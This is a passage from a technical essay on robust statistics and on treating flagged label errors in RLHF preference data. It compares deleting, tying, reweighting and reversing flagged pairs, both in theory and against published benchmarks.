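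Hampel concluded from reports on engineering, industrial, medical and seismological data that 5–10% of values are usually wrong. Even moderate errors can make the mean much less efficient. When a tenth of the data come from a distribution with three times the usual spread, the mean's efficiency drops to about 70%, so it needs over 40% more data to match the best possible estimator. Trimming 6% of the readings from each end keeps the efficiency above about 95%.

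Hampel also reports simulations by John Tukey that compared outright rejection with other methods. When the errors lay far from the good data, rejecting them and averaging the rest did about as well as the best alternatives. But when the data had somewhat heavier tails than a normal distribution, rejection did considerably worse than many other robust estimators. A rejection rule treats an observation as completely good up to the cut-off and completely bad just beyond it, but heavier-tailed data has no such boundary. Many flagged preference labels also lack a clear boundary between good and bad. In the ensemble experiment described earlier, GPT-4 agreed with only 54% of the labels whose mean margin was near zero, so a cut-off at zero falls where good and bad labels are most mixed.

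### Outliers that hide each other

Suppose an eighth reading is also 14.0. Both outliers now lie only 1.62 standard deviations from the mean, inside Chauvenet's limit of 1.86 for eight readings, so his rule keeps both, although it rejected the first when it was the only outlier. This effect is called masking. A standard remedy for a single outlier is to leave out the suspect before calculating the mean and spread, but that doesn't solve the problem here because the other 14.0 still inflates the spread. Each outlier then gets a score of 2.1, below the 2.5 that *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression* (She and Owen, 2010) gives as a reasonable threshold. Peirce's rule is less prone to masking because it tests several suspects together.

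Swamping is the reverse error, in which outliers make sound observations look bad. The original seven readings have a mean of 10.57. If their standard deviation is known to be 0.15, rejecting everything more than three standard deviations from the mean removes the 14.0 and five of the six sound readings, leaving only 10.2 as the new estimate. Anscombe warned against this and advised rejecting only the observation with the largest residual, then recalculating before looking for another.

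A reward model trained on mostly biased labels can both miss the labels that share its bias (masking) and wrongly flag the unbiased ones (swamping).

She and Owen treat finding outliers and fitting the data as a single problem. They give every observation its own shift, $\gamma_i$, which is zero unless the observation is an outlier. For repeated readings of a quantity $\mu$ the model is

$$x_i = \mu + \gamma_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

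where $\varepsilon_i$ is ordinary measurement error. In regression, the prediction for case $i$ takes the place of $\mu$. The model has more unknowns than observations and could explain everything with shifts, so the fit has to penalise them. One option is to minimise

$$\tfrac12\sum_i (x_i - \mu - \gamma_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |\gamma_i| .$$

With $\lambda = 0.3$, the solution for the seven readings is $\mu = 10.05$, with a shift of 3.65 for the last reading and no shift for the others. This is Huber's estimate, and She and Owen prove that the two match in regression generally. Subtracting the shift moves the outlier from 14.0 to 10.35, which has the same effect as giving it a weight of 0.08. Hard thresholding, which sets each shift to either zero or the full residual, gives a shift of 4.0 and an estimate of 10.0, the same as after deletion. In this model, the penalty on the shifts determines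 whether an outlier gets a lower weight or is effectively deleted.

The choice of penalty matters most in regression, where some cases have unusual inputs and therefore strongly influence the fitted line. She and Owen used a well-known artificial dataset of 75 cases, the first ten of which are outliers. The penalty on absolute size missed all ten outliers and flagged cases 11 to 14, which are sound. No value of $\lambda$ avoided flagging the sound cases. Hard thresholding flagged exactly the ten outliers and estimated their shifts at between 9.7 and 10.8, when the true shift was 10.

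Hard thresholding depends on its starting point, however, and She and Owen generally begin from a preliminary robust fit. If it starts from the mean of the seven readings with a threshold of 0.3, all seven residuals exceed the threshold. The method then assigns every reading its own shift, and the estimate stays at 10.57. Luo and colleagues' reweighting method for preference pairs also depends on its starting point, an ordinary DPO fit, and its guarantees require that fit to point in the right direction.

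### What removal does to later conclusions

After removing outliers, people usually analyse the remaining data as if nothing had been removed. Chen and Bien (2017) call this "detect-and-forget" in *Valid Inference Corrected for Outlier Removal*. This is a problem because the analyst has used the same data both to choose what to remove and to draw conclusions.

One study simulated 19 ordinary points and one shifted point, removed the point with the most influence on a fitted line, and calculated 95% confidence intervals from the rest. When the shifted point was obvious, the intervals covered the true line 95% of the time. As it moved closer to the others, coverage fell, because the rule more often removed a sound point that happened to be extreme. The study's correction accounts for the removal step and pulls the intervals towards the removed point, which restored 95% coverage. It requires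 a removal rule that can be written mathematically, so it can't be used when someone chose outliers by looking at a plot. It would presumably be no easier to apply to a filter made of ten language models.

Chen and Bien point out that simply splitting the data doesn't solve the problem, because the half kept for the final analysis may contain outliers too. Removing outliers from both halves brings the original problem back. An extreme example in preference data is deleting every test pair with a negative margin, which leaves the reward model agreeing with 100% of the remaining labels.

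A removal rule can also favour the conclusion the analyst hopes to reach. Suppose a researcher compares two groups and removes outliers from each separately. The same high value may be an outlier in the lower-scoring group but not in the higher-scoring one, so it is removed only from the lower-scoring group, which widens the gap. Chance differences then look larger and more certain than they are. The researcher can avoid this by applying one cut-off to everyone, regardless of group. In preference data, a similar problem arises when the target set used for cleaning consists of examples with short winning answers, because length then influences which labels are deleted. If the reward model later prefers short answers, that is not evidence that the deleted labels were wrong.

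Even without errors or bad intentions, a result may depend on very few observations. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, looked for the small set of observations whose removal would change a study's conclusion the most. With 400 observations and an analysis that takes one second, checking every set of four would take over 33 years, so they calculated how fast the result changes as each observation's weight falls and added up the largest changes.

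For a mean $\bar x$, this rate is $(x_i - \bar x)/n$. It predicts that dropping the 14.0 lowers the mean of the seven readings by 0.49, but the true drop is 0.57. The approximation works best when only a small share of the data is removed.

In a study of microcredit in Mexico, removing a single household out of 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated average effect on profit. In the Oregon Medicaid experiment, removing under 1% of the data changed the sign of some health effects. Other results held after 5% or even 10% of the data was removed. Trimming extreme outcomes in a study of cash transfers did not necessarily make its results less fragile. Results can be fragile when the effect is small compared with the noise, even if the model is right and the data contain no gross errors. Broderick and colleagues advise against discarding fragile results and suggest treating them as less likely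 to hold in somewhat different populations.

Influence scores for preference pairs use the same kind of derivative, but of the loss on the target set instead of the study's result. A good pair may therefore get a high score when the dataset contains little relevant evidence.

### What carries over to preference pairs

A measurement can be wrong by any amount, but a preference label has only two possible values, which limits the damage one label can do. The ordinary loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ pulls the margin $m$ upwards with a strength of $\sigma(-m)$, which lies between 0 and 1. The pull is 0.12 at a margin of +2, 0.88 at −2, and almost 1 at −10. The loss therefore already resembles Huber's estimator, because the pull grows as the model contradicts the label more strongly, but only up to a cap. It differs from rejection because the pull never falls back towards zero, however negative the margin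 becomes, although it does under some robust losses for preference data.

The cap limits how hard a pair can pull on the margin, but not how hard it can pull on the model's parameters. If the score is a weighted sum of features such as length and politeness, a pair pulls on each weight by $\sigma(-m)$ times the difference between the two responses on that feature. An extremely long response can therefore give one wrong label a lot of leverage. Huber's method fails in the same situation in regression.

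Because labels have only two values, no method can move an outlying label slightly closer to the rest. Suppose ten people compare the two replies to "God bless" described earlier, and six prefer the detached one. If their labels are 1 and the other four are 0, the mean is 0.6. Winsorizing up to three labels at each end changes nothing, because it replaces each label with one of the same value. Winsorizing four turns every label into a 1. The median is also 1, as is the mean after deleting the four 0s. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% preference corresponds to a score difference of 0.41, while unanimity corresponds to no finite difference. With the seven readings, the choice between robust methods moved the estimate by at most 0.05. Here, it determines whether the estimate stays at 0.6 or becomes 1.

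Contamination in preference data can also be higher than the 5–10% that Hampel considered usual. When Min and colleagues had people judge random Anthropic-HH pairs again, 13% of the labels in one sample and 33% in the other came out reversed. Some theory assumes far less contamination. Luo and colleagues note that the guarantees for R3M, an earlier method that gives each comparison its own shift and penalizes the shift's absolute size, require the number of corrupted labels to grow more slowly than the dataset. If that number grew with the square root of the dataset's size, 15,000 pairs would contain about 120 bad labels and 1.5 million pairs about 1,200, so the share would fall from 0.8% to 0.08%. There is no reason to expect such a fall when the additional labels come from the same kind of annotators. Luo and colleagues instead allow a fixed fraction of labels to be wrong, though their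 proof requires very large true margins.

Whether a fifth is too much depends on which labels are wrong. Suppose 75% of people prefer response A to response B. If a random fifth of the labels are reversed, the recorded share for A drops to 65% and the estimated score difference from 1.10 to 0.62, but A still wins. Random reversals can't change the winner until they reach half the data. But if every error favours B, because B is longer and some annotators reward length, reversing a fifth of all labels leaves A with 55%, and reversing a little over a quarter makes B the winner. If people split 55 to 45 in favour of A, reversing a little over 5% is enough. Anscombe's calculations assume that errors in different readings are independent, which isn't true when annotators share a preference for long answers.

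All of these methods also need most of the data to be right. Luo and colleagues' formulation is an especially clear example. Reversing every label and replacing every reliability weight $w$ with $1-w$ leaves the value of their objective unchanged, so the objective alone cannot distinguish a mostly correct dataset from a mostly reversed one. The method separates the two only through its starting fit, which treats the recorded labels as correct.

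When measuring the length of a table, it is sensible to follow the majority of readings, because the table has one length and a stray reading comes from a slip. Hampel describes the purpose of robust estimation as learning about the bulk of the data. He says this doesn't apply when the members of a population truly differ and one wants their average, and gives incomes as an example. A few very high incomes may look like outliers, but a method that discounts them will give the wrong average.

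Anscombe made a similar distinction using a survey of people's heights. If a surprising height comes from a misread scale, the researcher can discard it and forget it. If it belongs to an unusually tall person, the researcher may still have reason to leave it out of a least-squares calculation, but Anscombe insisted that it "should not be forgotten" and that a correct summary would report the outliers alongside the analysis of the rest. The four people who honestly preferred the warm reply to "God bless" are like the tall person, but in the dataset their labels look the same as those of four people who clicked the wrong button.

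## What does each treatment do to a reward model?

Every treatment of a flagged pair changes its weight $w$, its label $q$, or both. The slope of the loss shows what those changes do in training. Let $p = \sigma(m)$ be the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded winner. As the margin grows, $\log\sigma(m)$ rises at the rate $1-p$ and $\log\sigma(-m)$ falls at the rate $p$, so the loss from the first section has the slope

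$$\frac{d\ell}{dm} = -w\,\bigl[\,q(1-p) - (1-q)\,p\,\bigr] = -w\,(q-p).$$

Training moves the margin against this slope, so each pair pushes its own margin by

$$\text{push} = w\,(q-p).$$

A positive push raises the recorded winner's score relative to the loser's. The table shows the push at three values of $p$. The first, 0.12, comes from the car pair, which had a margin of −2. The values 0.3 and 0.2 are again arbitrary.

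| Treatment | Push | p = 0.12 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 1 − p | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Reweight to 0.3 | 0.3(1 − p) | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Tie | ½ − p | 0.38 | 0 | −0.38 |
| Soft label of 0.2 | 0.2 − p | 0.08 | −0.30 | −0.68 |
| Delete | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse | −p | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.88 |

### Why a deleted pair is not a tie

The model already scores the roadside assistance answer higher than the Car2Go answer by 2. Labelling the car pair a tie pulls that gap towards 0, so it still pushes the Car2Go answer up, at a little under half the strength of the original label. Deleting the pair leaves the other pairs to determine the gap. The two treatments have the same push only when the model already scores the two responses equally.

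A tie is the better treatment when the two responses are equally good. If one is much longer, the tie trains the reward model to score them equally despite the difference in length, which deletion can't do. In a footnote about Atari clips in which neither player scored, Christiano and colleagues remark that ties give the reward model significant information as long as they are not too common.

*To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies the same distinction in its simulated annotators. When both recordings of an agent's behaviour fall below a quality threshold, the annotator skips the question and no pair enters the data. When the two are nearly indistinguishable, it labels the pair 0.5. The two answers about robbing a neighbour's house belong with the skipped questions. Labelling them a tie would teach the reward model to score them alike, which may be accurate. But neither a tie nor a deletion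 would teach it that a refusal is better than both, which requires a new pair that includes a refusal.

### What reversal adds to deletion

Reversing a label changes the push by exactly 1, from $1-p$ to $-p$, whatever the model predicts. Deletion alone accounts for $1-p$ of that change, and reversal adds the remaining $p$. Deletion therefore achieves 88% of the change for the car pair and 98% for a pair at a margin of −4. The model already ranks such pairs in the reversed order, so the reversed label adds little push.

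The same arithmetic explains why a wrong label does so much damage if it stays in the dataset. As the model improves, the remaining wrong labels affect its training more strongly. *ROPO* (2024) points out this effect for DPO.

Reversal adds most when $p$ is near one half, and flags tend to be least reliable there. In the ensemble experiment described earlier, reversing the labels with a mean margin near zero would have introduced slightly more errors than it removed, judging by GPT-4's verdicts.

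The pushes described above are for one moment, and $p$ changes during training. A new reward model starts with margins near 0, so a reversed pair first pushes at about −0.5, then more weakly as the model learns the same ranking from other pairs. If no other pair supports that ranking, $p$ stays near one half and the model can learn it only from the reversed label. Reversal is therefore nearly redundant for a common kind of mistake, such as a preference for padding, when most labels in the dataset avoid it. It matters more when the rest of the dataset hardly covers the flagged pair's subject.

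### How precise must the flags be?

Suppose that a share $a$ of the flagged labels is correct, so the flag precision is $1-a$. If somebody replaced every flagged label with a correct one, a share $a$ of the pairs would push by $1-p$ and the rest by $-p$. The average is

$$a(1-p) + (1-a)(-p) = a - p.$$

This is the right push, and a treatment's error is the size of the difference between its push and this one. With $w=1$, a treatment that sets the label to $q$ pushes by $q-p$, so its error is the distance between $q$ and $a$. Deleting a pair gives a push of 0, as would a soft label of $q=p$, so deletion amounts to accepting the model's current prediction for that pair.

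Min and colleagues had new annotators check 100 flagged labels. The annotators found 47 wrong, 38 right and 15 tied, which gives $a = 0.455$ if each tie counts as half right. The last column combines this value with an assumed $p$ of 0.3.

| Treatment | Acts like a label of | Error | With a = 0.455 and p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 1 | 1 − a | 0.545 |
| Reverse | 0 | a | 0.455 |
| Delete | p | \|a − p\| | 0.155 |
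| Tie | ½ | \|a − ½\| | 0.045 |
| Soft label equal to a | a | 0 | 0 |

The model gives the recorded winners a 30% chance, but the new annotators chose them 45.5% of the time, so the right push here is +0.155, still in the recorded winners' favour. Reversing the labels pushes by −0.3, in the wrong direction. The tie does well because $a$ happens to be near one half, and the soft label does best because it uses a number that can only come from fresh judgments.

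Leaving flagged examples alone, deleting them and reversing them correspond to the values 1, $p$ and 0, and the best choice is the one whose value is closest to $a$. The break-even points are therefore the midpoints between these values. Reversing beats leaving alone when precision exceeds ½, and beats deleting only when precision exceeds $1-p/2$. Deleting beats leaving alone when precision exceeds $(1-p)/2$.

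| p | Leave alone if precision is below | Delete if between | Reverse if above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% and 75% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 35% | 35% and 85% | 85% |
| 0.12 | 44% | 44% and 94% | 94% |

Whatever the value of $p$, deletion is the best treatment over a range of precision exactly 50 points wide. For $p=0.3$, Min and colleagues' 100 most suspicious pairs, at 54.5%, are well inside that range. The 500 pairs with the lowest margins in the ensemble experiment are probably inside it too. GPT-4 rejected 84% of their labels, so reversal would beat deletion only if $p$ were above 0.32, which is unlikely for the most strongly contradicted pairs in the dataset. The influence detector that caught 80% of the planted length errors had a precision of only 14%, so by this calculation the pairs it flagged are better left alone unless $p$ is above 0.72.

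This first-order calculation assumes that all flagged pairs share one $p$ and one $a$, which will be only roughly true of real data. In practice, precision probably rises as $p$ falls, so it would make sense to sort the flagged pairs into groups by $p$ and have people check a sample from each.

It also requires $p$ to come from a model that has not trained on the pair, since training on a label raises the probability the model gives it. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) found that estimating the rate of reversed labels from the same comparisons used to fit the reward gave too low a figure, so it fitted the reward on four folds of the data and estimated the rate on comparisons outside them.

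Finally, the calculation ignores variance. Deleting pairs leaves less data, which makes the fitted scores noisier. If enough data is lost, keeping the pairs at a lower weight could be better. Squaring the error on each pair before averaging would not change the break-even points, because it adds the same amount, $a(1-a)$, to every treatment.

### Random errors shrink margins, systematic errors move them

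No detector finds every wrong label, and the effect of the ones that remain depends on their pattern. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analyse the simplest pattern, in which each label has the same chance $e$ of being reversed. If annotators prefer response A with probability $s$, the dataset records A as the winner with probability

$$(1-e)\,s + e\,(1-s) = e + (1-2e)\,s.$$

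When $e$ is below one half, this exceeds one half exactly when $s$ does, which is why A still won in the earlier example after a random fifth of the labels were reversed. The margins shrink, and large ones shrink most. At $e = 0.3$, a 60% preference becomes 54%, and a 95% preference becomes 68%, which cuts its margin from 2.94 to 0.75. A unanimous preference becomes 70%, so no margin can exceed 0.85.

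Smaller margins need not matter when a reward model is used to choose the best of several responses, because, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes, that choice depends only on the order of the scores. Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to the size of the scores. When they shrink, the penalty for drifting from the starting model restricts the language model more, and the developer has to lower the penalty to compensate.

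Random errors also increase the amount of data that training needs. For simple models and a known error rate $e$, Chowdhury and colleagues' bound implies that training needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs to reach the same accuracy as with error-free data. This is 1.6 times as many at 10% errors, 6.25 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

The guarantee that rankings survive applies only to pairs that annotators compare directly. Suppose A's true score is 5 above C's, B's is 2 above D's, and D's is 2 above C's, which puts B 4 above C and 1 below A. Annotators compare only A with C, B with D, and D with C. With 30% of the labels reversed, the gap between A and C shrinks to 0.83. The gaps between B and D and between D and C each shrink to 0.63, which puts B 1.26 above C. A reward model that fits these comparisons therefore ranks B above A. Preference datasets usually compare a response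 with just one other, so a reward model learns most rankings indirectly.

Two common corrections for random errors work in opposite directions. Conservative DPO uses soft labels, set to $1-e$, which lower each push by $e$. This shrinks margins that the errors have already shrunk. At $e=0.2$, the errors turn a unanimous preference into 80%, and the soft labels turn 80% into 68%. The correction by Chowdhury and colleagues adds $e/(1-2e)$ to each push, which raises the car pair's push from 0.88 to 1.21 at the same $e$. It also increases the push from wrong labels, but right labels outnumber them, and the average push is the same as with clean labels.

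They tested both on reward models for writing positive film reviews, with 40% of the labels reversed. Language models trained against the uncorrected reward model earned a mean true reward of 0.78, compared with 0.87 for soft labels, 0.94 for their correction and 0.99 for clean data. Soft labels helped even though they shrink the margins further, perhaps because they discourage the model from memorising individual labels. The experimenters knew the error rate, which one has to estimate or tune on real data.

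More data doesn't remove systematic errors. If annotators score each answer on its true merit plus a bonus for length, a Bradley-Terry model learns the sum, and a larger dataset only makes it learn the bonus more precisely. Pan and colleagues make the same point about error rates that vary between examples. If an example's error rate is high, the wrong label dominates training on that example, even when the average error rate across the dataset is low.

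Balancing the dataset may not help either. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) considers annotators who favour answers that agree with the user. Even if a dataset contains prompts from both sides of a political dispute and leans towards neither, the reward model still learns to score agreement highly, because annotators rewarded it on both sides.

Adding annotators does not remove a bias they share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift what annotators reward. Averaging over many labels would cancel independent fluctuations around a stable preference, but not a lasting shift in one direction. They present this effect of stress as a hypothesis and have not yet measured it.

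### Tests with deliberately reversed labels

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) ran an early test of how much random label error reward models tolerate. They reversed a random share of the labels in four preference datasets, then trained models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on them. Performance held up until they had reversed 30–40% of the labels. At 30%, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Their predicted probabilities clustered near 0.5, as the formula for uniform errors implies, but their rankings did not reverse.

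Those percentages overstate how well the models did, because guessing gets half the pairs right. If a model's best accuracy were 70%, keeping 79% of it would mean an accuracy of about 55%, only five points above guessing. The lowest figure came from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on Anthropic-HH, and the smaller models lost less on that dataset.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) finds a similarly gradual decline on RewardBench. Average accuracy was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% after replacing a quarter of them with random ones and 75.7% after replacing half. A random label matches the original about half the time, so replacing half the labels reverses roughly 25% of them. Accuracy fell less on safety questions than on reasoning or the harder chat questions.

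A newer test suggests that accuracy is a poor measure of how reversed labels affect a reward model. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed 10% to 50% of the labels in the full Anthropic-HH training set, about 160,000 pairs, and trained two reward models on each version. For the smaller model, with 86 million parameters, reversing 10% of the labels lowered test accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but the model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from one trained on the original labels. Its average margin halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed, and the average margin of the larger model, with 2 billion parameters, halved at about 33%.

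Although the errors were random, reversing 30% of the labels raised the correlation between a response's score and its length from 0.16 to 0.29 in the smaller model. Length apparently counted for more as the evidence for subtler qualities weakened, an effect that the formula for uniform errors doesn't predict.

Wu then used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the model trained on the original labels. Selection improved these scores less as more labels were reversed. With 50% of labels reversed, it did no better than choosing at random, although the damaged model's own scores kept rising with the number of responses. The scoring model was trained on the same imperfect dataset, so the test measures departure from the original labels more than loss of quality.

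Label errors that depend on the pair seem to do more harm. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reversed labels with a probability that depended on features such as length, and every existing method it tested lost accuracy sharply as the share of reversed labels grew. Plain DPO was among the worst affected, while methods designed for noisy labels lost less accuracy.

It is still unclear which wrong labels do the most harm. Wu compared reversing the 30% of pairs with the largest margins and the 30% with the smallest. Reversing the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the large-margin pairs left it largely intact. Wu attributes this to small-margin pairs driving most of the learning. That is true when labels are correct, since a correctly labelled large-margin pair soon stops pushing the model. But a large-margin pair with a reversed label pushes at almost full strength,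 and its two responses usually differ more, so the push formula predicts the opposite result. Until someone repeats the experiment, Wu's result is a weak basis for deciding which flagged pairs to treat first.

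## Is it better to delete a flagged pair or to reverse its label?

Reversal beats deletion only when nearly all the flags are right, according to the calculation in the previous section. Experiments that train whole models both ways are a better guide, but there are few of them because most studies of reversal compare it only with leaving the flagged pairs unchanged.

### A direct comparison

The most direct comparison is PrefCleanBench, a benchmark in which Yeh and Li tried 13 cleaning methods on four datasets: Anthropic-HH (about 161,000 training pairs), PKU-SafeRLHF (73,000), UltraFeedback (55,000) and HelpSteer2 (fewer than 9,000). They trained the open model Llama3-8B on each cleaned version and on the original data, first to imitate the winning responses and then with DPO on the pairs, and compared the answers. The benchmark therefore tests language models, not reward models.

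Five of the detectors come in two versions, one that deletes the flagged pairs and one that reverses them:

- The GPT-4o judge scores both responses and flags the pair if the labelled loser scores higher.
- The reward gap is the average margin of eight models trained on the dataset itself. It flags a fixed share of pairs with the lowest margins.
- The unanimous vote flags a pair if all six outside reward models prefer the labelled loser.
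- The majority vote uses the same six models and flags a pair if more than half of them prefer the loser.
- The difficulty gap measures how much the prompt helps a language model predict each response, and flags pairs in which it helps much more with the winner than with the loser.

Yeh and Li measured success in two ways. The average reward is the mean score that URM, a reward model not used in the cleaning, gave to a model's answers. The win-tie rate is the share of 200 test prompts on which GPT-4o judged the answer from the model trained on cleaned data to be at least as good as the answer from the model trained on the original data. Each cell in the table of average rewards gives the result for deletion first, then reversal.

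| Detector | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority vote | 7.29 / 7.01 | 4.25 / 4.03 | 8.48 / 3.18 | 6.83 / 5.46 |
| Unanimous vote | 6.28 / 6.84 | 4.05 / 4.02 | 3.27 / 3.20 | 5.21 / 5.37 |
| GPT-4o judge | 6.11 / 5.77 | 4.19 / 3.99 | 6.93 / 5.75 | 5.66 / 5.30 |
| Reward gap | 6.33 / 5.25 | 3.89 / 4.11 | 6.48 / 6.13 | 6.53 / 5.21 |
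| Difficulty gap | 5.82 / 5.33 | 3.99 / 4.07 | 7.11 / 5.23 | 6.75 / 5.50 |

Deletion scored higher than reversal in 16 of the 20 comparisons. It also beat no cleaning in 13 of the 20, while reversal did so in only 3. Deletion had the higher win-tie rate in 14 comparisons and reversal in 5, with one draw.

Reversal earned a higher reward than deletion in four cases, but in three of them it did no better than the uncleaned data. The fourth is the unanimous vote on Anthropic-HH, where reversal scored 6.84 and deletion 6.28. The unanimous vote's flags should be more precise than the majority vote's, but in the human check described earlier, a similar vote on this dataset had a precision only slightly above one half. That should have been too low for reversal to beat deletion.

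The unanimous vote on PKU-SafeRLHF roughly halved the average reward under both treatments. This is hard to explain, because majority-vote deletion removed every pair that all six models rejected, plus some others, yet it raised the reward to 8.48. Two other scoring models ranked these results in the same order, so the difference is probably not specific to URM. Three of the four voting results on this dataset are close to 3.2, which may mean that training went wrong in the same way each time. The largest gap in the table, 8.48 against 3.18, involves one of those three, so it is weak evidence about which treatment is better.

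Yeh and Li also tested majority-vote deletion, but not reversal, with seven other training algorithms and four other base models. Deletion gave a higher average reward than no cleaning in 37 of these 44 comparisons. Five of the seven exceptions came from changing the base model, and four of those five involved either a model that was not among the largest tested or a very small difference. Deleting pairs that most outside reward models reject therefore seems fairly dependable, at least as measured by average reward.

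### Why reversal did worse

To find out why reversal did badly, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. The kept pairs tended to have a clear instruction or a specific question. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as just a greeting, a vague question, or a request to write product descriptions with no information about the products. The responses to these were usually generic or made up, and no label could make such a pair useful. Some of the flagged labels were also correct, so reversing them introduced new errors.

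Reversal has a second drawback in this benchmark that the loss formula doesn't cover. In the first stage of training, the model learns to imitate the winning responses, so reversing a pair also changes which response it copies. If both responses are poor, reversal replaces one bad example with another, while deletion removes both. Developers who train only a reward model don't have this problem, and reversal might work somewhat better for them.

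The poor prompts also complicate the case for deletion. Two of the other methods in PrefCleanBench ignore the labels and keep about 6,000 prompts, chosen for complexity or for diversity. On Anthropic-HH, this discarded over 95% of the data but raised the average reward from 6.00 to about 6.7. Both methods also beat no cleaning on PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2, though not on UltraFeedback. Some of the benefit of deleting flagged pairs therefore probably comes from better prompts rather than from removing wrong labels. Deleting the same number of pairs at random would have helped to separate these effects, but none of the 13 methods does that.

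### How much to delete

The reward gap and the difficulty gap only rank pairs, so the user must choose how many to delete. Yeh and Li tried deleting 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the pairs. The table gives the average rewards when the reward gap was used for the ranking.

| Dataset | No cleaning | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 6.14 | 5.93 | 6.33 | 6.06 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.99 | 3.89 | 3.84 | 3.73 |
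| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.00 | 6.48 | 5.88 | 5.87 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 5.66 | 6.53 | 6.40 | 6.54 |

Yeh and Li conclude that the best rate is between 20% and 30%, but the table hardly supports a general rule. On UltraFeedback, every extra deletion lowered the reward. On HelpSteer2, deleting a tenth of the pairs lowered the score by 0.85, and deleting another tenth brought it back up to about where it started. The first 900 pairs are unlikely to have been valuable and the next 900 harmful by almost the same amount, so results on a dataset this small probably vary by several tenths of a point or more between runs.

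The main results for these two detectors use whichever rate did best, which Yeh and Li could only know after seeing the scores. This favours cleaning over no cleaning, since cleaning is tried at four rates. It also affects the comparison with reversal. For the difficulty gap on UltraFeedback, reversal scores 4.07 and beats the main result for deletion, which is 3.99 at a rate of 40%. Deletion at a rate of 10% scored 4.17 and would have won.

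### How far to trust the benchmark

PrefCleanBench has no verified labels, so it can't show how much of reversal's worse performance came from wrong flags and how much came from other faults in the pairs. Yeh and Li suggest building a benchmark with some human-verified labels.

The win-tie rate is a weak measure because it counts ties as successes. If two models were equally good and GPT-4o called a fifth of the comparisons ties, the rate would be 60%, so a rate above 50% doesn't necessarily mean that cleaning helped. Unanimous-vote deletion on PKU-SafeRLHF halved the average reward but still has a win-tie rate of 52.5%. With 200 prompts, the rate also has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Under the majority vote, deletion and reversal differ by two prompts on Anthropic-HH and three on UltraFeedback.

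GPT-4o is both the cleaner and the judge, with the same version and prompt in each role, which should favour the models trained on data it cleaned. But the deletion version of that method had a win-tie rate below 50% on two datasets, so any advantage can't have been large. Yeh and Li also compared GPT-4o with human judges on 50 pairs of answers and report significant agreement.

These weaknesses affect the size of the gains more than the ranking of deletion and reversal. The results have no error bars, and many individual differences are small enough to be due to chance. But deletion beat reversal under most detectors, and with the majority vote it did so on all four datasets with each of three scoring models.

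### Experiments that support reversal

In 2024, Wang and colleagues reported one of the earlier successes with reversing labels. They sorted the Anthropic-HH training pairs into ten equal groups by the mean margin of their ten reward models, then trained a new reward model on each group alone. On the validation set, the models trained on the two lowest groups did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Reversing the labels in the two lowest groups made the models trained on them considerably better.

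That result is less informative than it looks. Reversing every label in a training set should reverse the learned scores, so a model that was right 40% of the time would be right about 60% of the time. The experiment shows that the lowest fifth of the labels contain information in the wrong direction, but not that the reversed pairs would improve a model already trained on the other four fifths.

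Wang and colleagues then trained on the full data, with and without reversing the suspect labels. The model trained without reversal was more accurate on the original validation labels, until its accuracy began to fall late in training. The model trained with reversal was steadier on validation pairs whose labels GPT-4 had supplied or confirmed. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the model trained without reversal was learning the dataset's errors. That is plausible, but the conclusion depends on trusting GPT-4 over the original annotators.

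They also trained language models against these reward models. In GPT-4's evaluations, all of their methods made answers to harmful prompts noticeably better, but one of those methods changed only the loss and reversed no labels, so reversal can't explain all of the improvement. They never compared reversal directly with deleting the same pairs, and they recommend reversal only when one can identify the wrong labels accurately.

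Min and colleagues reversed the labels that their influence scores marked as most harmful in the two datasets with planted errors. They measured accuracy on pairs with the preference they wanted and on pairs with the opposite preference.

| Training data | Short winners | Long winners |
|---|---|---|
| Planted length errors | 49.9% | 44.9% |
| After reversing 3.3% of labels | 54.5% | 42.8% |
| After reversing 6.6% | 59.4% | 40.8% |
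| After reversing 9.8% | 64.1% | 38.1% |
| No planted errors | 58.5% | 41.8% |

Reversing 9.8% of the labels raised accuracy on short winners by 14 points, to well above the accuracy with no planted errors. Min and colleagues suggest that reversal also corrected errors already in the dataset, and some of the reversals probably did. But they apparently measured the gain on the same target set used to select the flags, and accuracy on long winners fell by 7 points. The average of the two accuracies rose by less than 4 points. In the sycophancy experiment, accuracy similarly rose by 16 points on the target set and fell by 6 on the opposite one. That target set has only 171 pairs, so the 16-point gain amounts to 28 pairs.

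The reward model's preference for short answers could also have grown stronger without the model getting better at judging answers. Most of the reversed labels were probably not planted errors, because the detector's precision, averaged over all thresholds, was only 24%. Min and colleagues compared reversal with the original labels and with error-free data, but not with deletion.

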